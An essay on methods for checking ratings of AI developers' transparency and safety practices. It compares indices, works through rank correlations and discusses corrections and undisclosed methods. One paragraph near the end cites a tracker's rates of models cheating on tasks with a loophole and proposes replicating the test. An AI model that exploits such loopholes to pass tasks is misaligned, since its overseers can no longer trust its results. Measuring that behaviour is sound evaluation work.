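Meta came top of the first Foundation Model Transparency Index with a score of 54, as Fortune's *Major AI models flunk transparency test* (2023) reported. The latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), puts Meta in the bottom half, along with Alibaba and DeepSeek. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney share last place with 14. Six of the thirteen developers, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about their models, such as size.

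A company can reply to its rating in at least three ways, and the rater should treat them differently. If the company points to a page the rater missed, the score should change if that page was public before the closing date. If the company shares something it has never published, the new information may deserve credit, but the earlier score was right. If the company argues that a criterion is unfair to it, it is disputing the method, and the rater should answer the objection without changing that one company's score.

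According to the Stanford team, developers disclosed new information for the second edition on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. So a large part of the rise from 37 to 58 came from the team asking for information, which is a real success for a project meant to increase disclosure. But it also means that the later fall to 41 could have several causes. Companies may have become more secretive, some may have stopped helping the team, and the new indicators may be harder. Measuring how much each contributed would require scoring the same companies in both years on the indicators that stayed the same.

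In 2023 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that releases its models openly, argued that the index distorted transparency because many of its indicators suited companies with a commercial product better than research projects that publish nearly everything. The results that year give this some support. BLOOMZ, an open research model that the index scored under Hugging Face, got 53, one point less than Meta's Llama 2, although Meta had disclosed very little about its training data. According to Fortune, BLOOMZ got 0% in the section on risk. That zero may be accurate, but the total then reflects how much a model's makers behave like a company more than it reflects their openness.

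The 2025 results only partly answer the objection. The five developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight others, both overall and in every domain, so the revised index doesn't penalize openness across the board. But Stanford CRFM puts three of those five in the bottom half, so the other two must be raising the average. A single score also mixes releasing a model's weights with explaining how the model was made, which are different kinds of openness.

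Company replies also bias ratings upward, because no company complains that its score is too high. Suppose a reviewer scores five of Larkfield's 65 criteria 25 points too low and another five 25 points too high. With equal weights, the errors cancel and the total is right. If Larkfield then successfully contests the five low scores, its total becomes 125/65, or almost two points, too high. A rival that didn't reply would get no such increase. The rater can limit this bias by having somebody recheck an equal number of favourable scores whenever it accepts corrections.

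A rating is less credible if the rater ignores a document that it missed and the company later produced, or publishes the old ranking even though the corrections it accepted would change it. A company's refusal to reply doesn't count for or against the rating.

One of the earliest ratings in this field handled companies' replies well. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, researchers scored companies' safety policies against 42 practices that the British government had recommended. *AI Safety Policies*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gives Meta 48% and links to Meta's response beside the score. It also offers an open spreadsheet, so readers can change scores they disagree with and see the effect on the total.

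### Steps 7 and 8: later conduct and corrections

A rating could pass all the earlier steps and still have nothing to do with how companies behave. Step 7 is to wait a year or two and compare the scores with what the companies did. The checker should choose which events to count beforehand, such as every promise with a due date, because otherwise it's easy to find one scandal at a low-rated company and call the rating confirmed. If highly rated companies break their promises as often as the others, that counts against any claim that the score reflects conduct.

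There are very few companies to compare, so a ranking can look predictive by chance. Suppose that two of the six developers in the top half of a ranking break a promise, and four of the six in the bottom half do. If the six promise-breakers were scattered at random over the ranking, a split at least this favourable to the rater would still turn up about 28% of the time. Counting many promises for each company would help only somewhat, because a careless company will tend to break several at once.

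A single case can still test the reasoning behind a method. Stelling and colleagues score only frameworks, partly because they regard them as continuing commitments, yet after nine months Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they had scored. One case doesn't refute their reasoning, but a framework is evidently less of a continuing commitment than they hoped.

Step 8 is to publish corrections, with the date, the old score, the new score and the reason. Silent changes count against a rater, and so does a long record with no corrections, since nobody gets hundreds of scores right the first time. A checker can easily test this by reporting a harmless slip and seeing whether the rater corrects it openly. For example, the Future of Life Institute writes "The eight companies include" in its Summer 2026 report and then lists nine. Alaga and colleagues print the same question for clarity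 as for comprehensiveness in their table of indicators. Neither slip affects a grade, but a rater that fixes small mistakes openly will probably do the same with bigger ones.

### Five companies and three raters

Someone with less time might skip the eight steps and just see whether different raters agree. SaferAI and the AI Safety Index have five companies in common. Here are the ranks among those five, with the squared difference (*d*²) from SaferAI's rank:

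| | SaferAI | Index, Winter 2025 | *d*² | Index, Summer 2026 | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 6 | | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns these differences into a number between −1, for opposite orders, and 1, for the same order. With *n* companies and no ties, it is

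ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

For Winter 2025 that gives 1 − 36/120, or 0.70, and for Summer 2026 it gives 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) ranks the five companies in the same order as the winter edition, so its correlation with SaferAI is also 0.70.

Five companies can be ranked in only 120 different orders, so a high rank correlation can easily arise by chance. If the index had ranked them at random, the correlation would have been 0.70 or more about 12% of the time, and 0.90 or more about 4% of the time.

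Nearly all of the agreement also comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both raters put them first and second, which most people who follow the industry would have guessed. Among the other three companies, the correlation was −0.5 in the winter and 0.5 in the summer. A correlation over three companies means very little, so neither figure counts as confirmation.

The rise from 0.70 to 0.90 doesn't show that the raters are converging either. It happened because Meta and xAI changed places in the index. In the winter, xAI had been ahead by 0.07 points, 1.17 to 1.10. A slightly more generous grade for Meta would have made the correlation 0.90 already. The dates also don't match. SaferAI's ranking is for frameworks from 2025, while the summer panel graded newer ones, so the higher correlation comes from the worse comparison. (The institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so anyone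 repeating this should look for newer scores.)

The raters also share material, since the institute builds on SaferAI's indicators and evidence. If SaferAI missed a passage in Meta's framework, the institute's reviewers may never have seen it, and both would wrongly mark Meta down.

The overlap is greatest in the index's grades for safety frameworks. In Winter 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had a C+, and Meta and xAI both had a D+. If companies with the same grade share the average of their ranks, the correlation with SaferAI is about 0.58, lower than for the totals. This is weak evidence that the panel wasn't simply copying SaferAI, because letter grades are so coarse.

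AI Lab Watch provides a third rating of one of the disputed pairs. It scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. The index also puts Google DeepMind ahead, while SaferAI had Meta ahead by a point. But the three raters aren't fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research for its grades on existential safety, and Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for the finding that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. All three raters also read the same company documents.

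The raters' disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind is more informative than the count. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two raters also consider evidence outside the frameworks. So Google DeepMind probably does more safety work that outsiders can see, although Meta promised slightly more in writing. Readers can work this out only because SaferAI published its reasons.

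A convincing comparison would need more companies and a rater that had gathered its own evidence. Including all twelve developers that SaferAI rated would be a good start.

### When the rater withholds its method

Most of the eight steps are impossible if the rater publishes only a score. The checker then has four options, all far less thorough than a full review.

The most useful way to review a rating is to test its predictions. On tasks with a loophole, Gray Swan's tracker lists cheating rates of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. An outsider can write new tasks of this kind and run each model 30 times. At the published rates, Gemini should cheat about 19 times and Claude about once, so even a small test could find the difference. Finding it would show that the rating holds for more than Gray Swan's own tasks. If the difference doesn't appear, the outsider can't tell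 whether Gray Swan made a mistake or the new tasks were just different. The White House review can't be tested this way because it has no published results.

Checking the facts a rater cites takes less work. Anyone can see whether a document exists, what it says and when it was published. This can discredit a rating whose facts are wrong, but it can't show that a grade is justified, because nobody outside knows how the rater got from the facts to the grade. Every fact in the OpenAI Report Card's entry on nonprofit control could be correct and the grade could still be arbitrary.

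Comparing a rating that has no published method with ratings that do can identify companies worth a closer look, such as one that ranks first in the unpublished-method rating but near the bottom of three others. The rater may have measured something else, though, or seen confidential evidence that the others lacked. Agreement isn't reassuring either, because the rater could have copied the public rankings.

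Finally, the checker can request the records. A request about a government rating has legal force, but officials can claim exemptions, as they did for all 30 records on the White House framework. A court challenge can take years, and the models may be obsolete by then. Freedom of information law doesn't apply to a private rater like Gray Swan, so the checker can only ask. It's best to ask for something specific that wouldn't help anyone cheat, such as the number of runs behind each failure rate.
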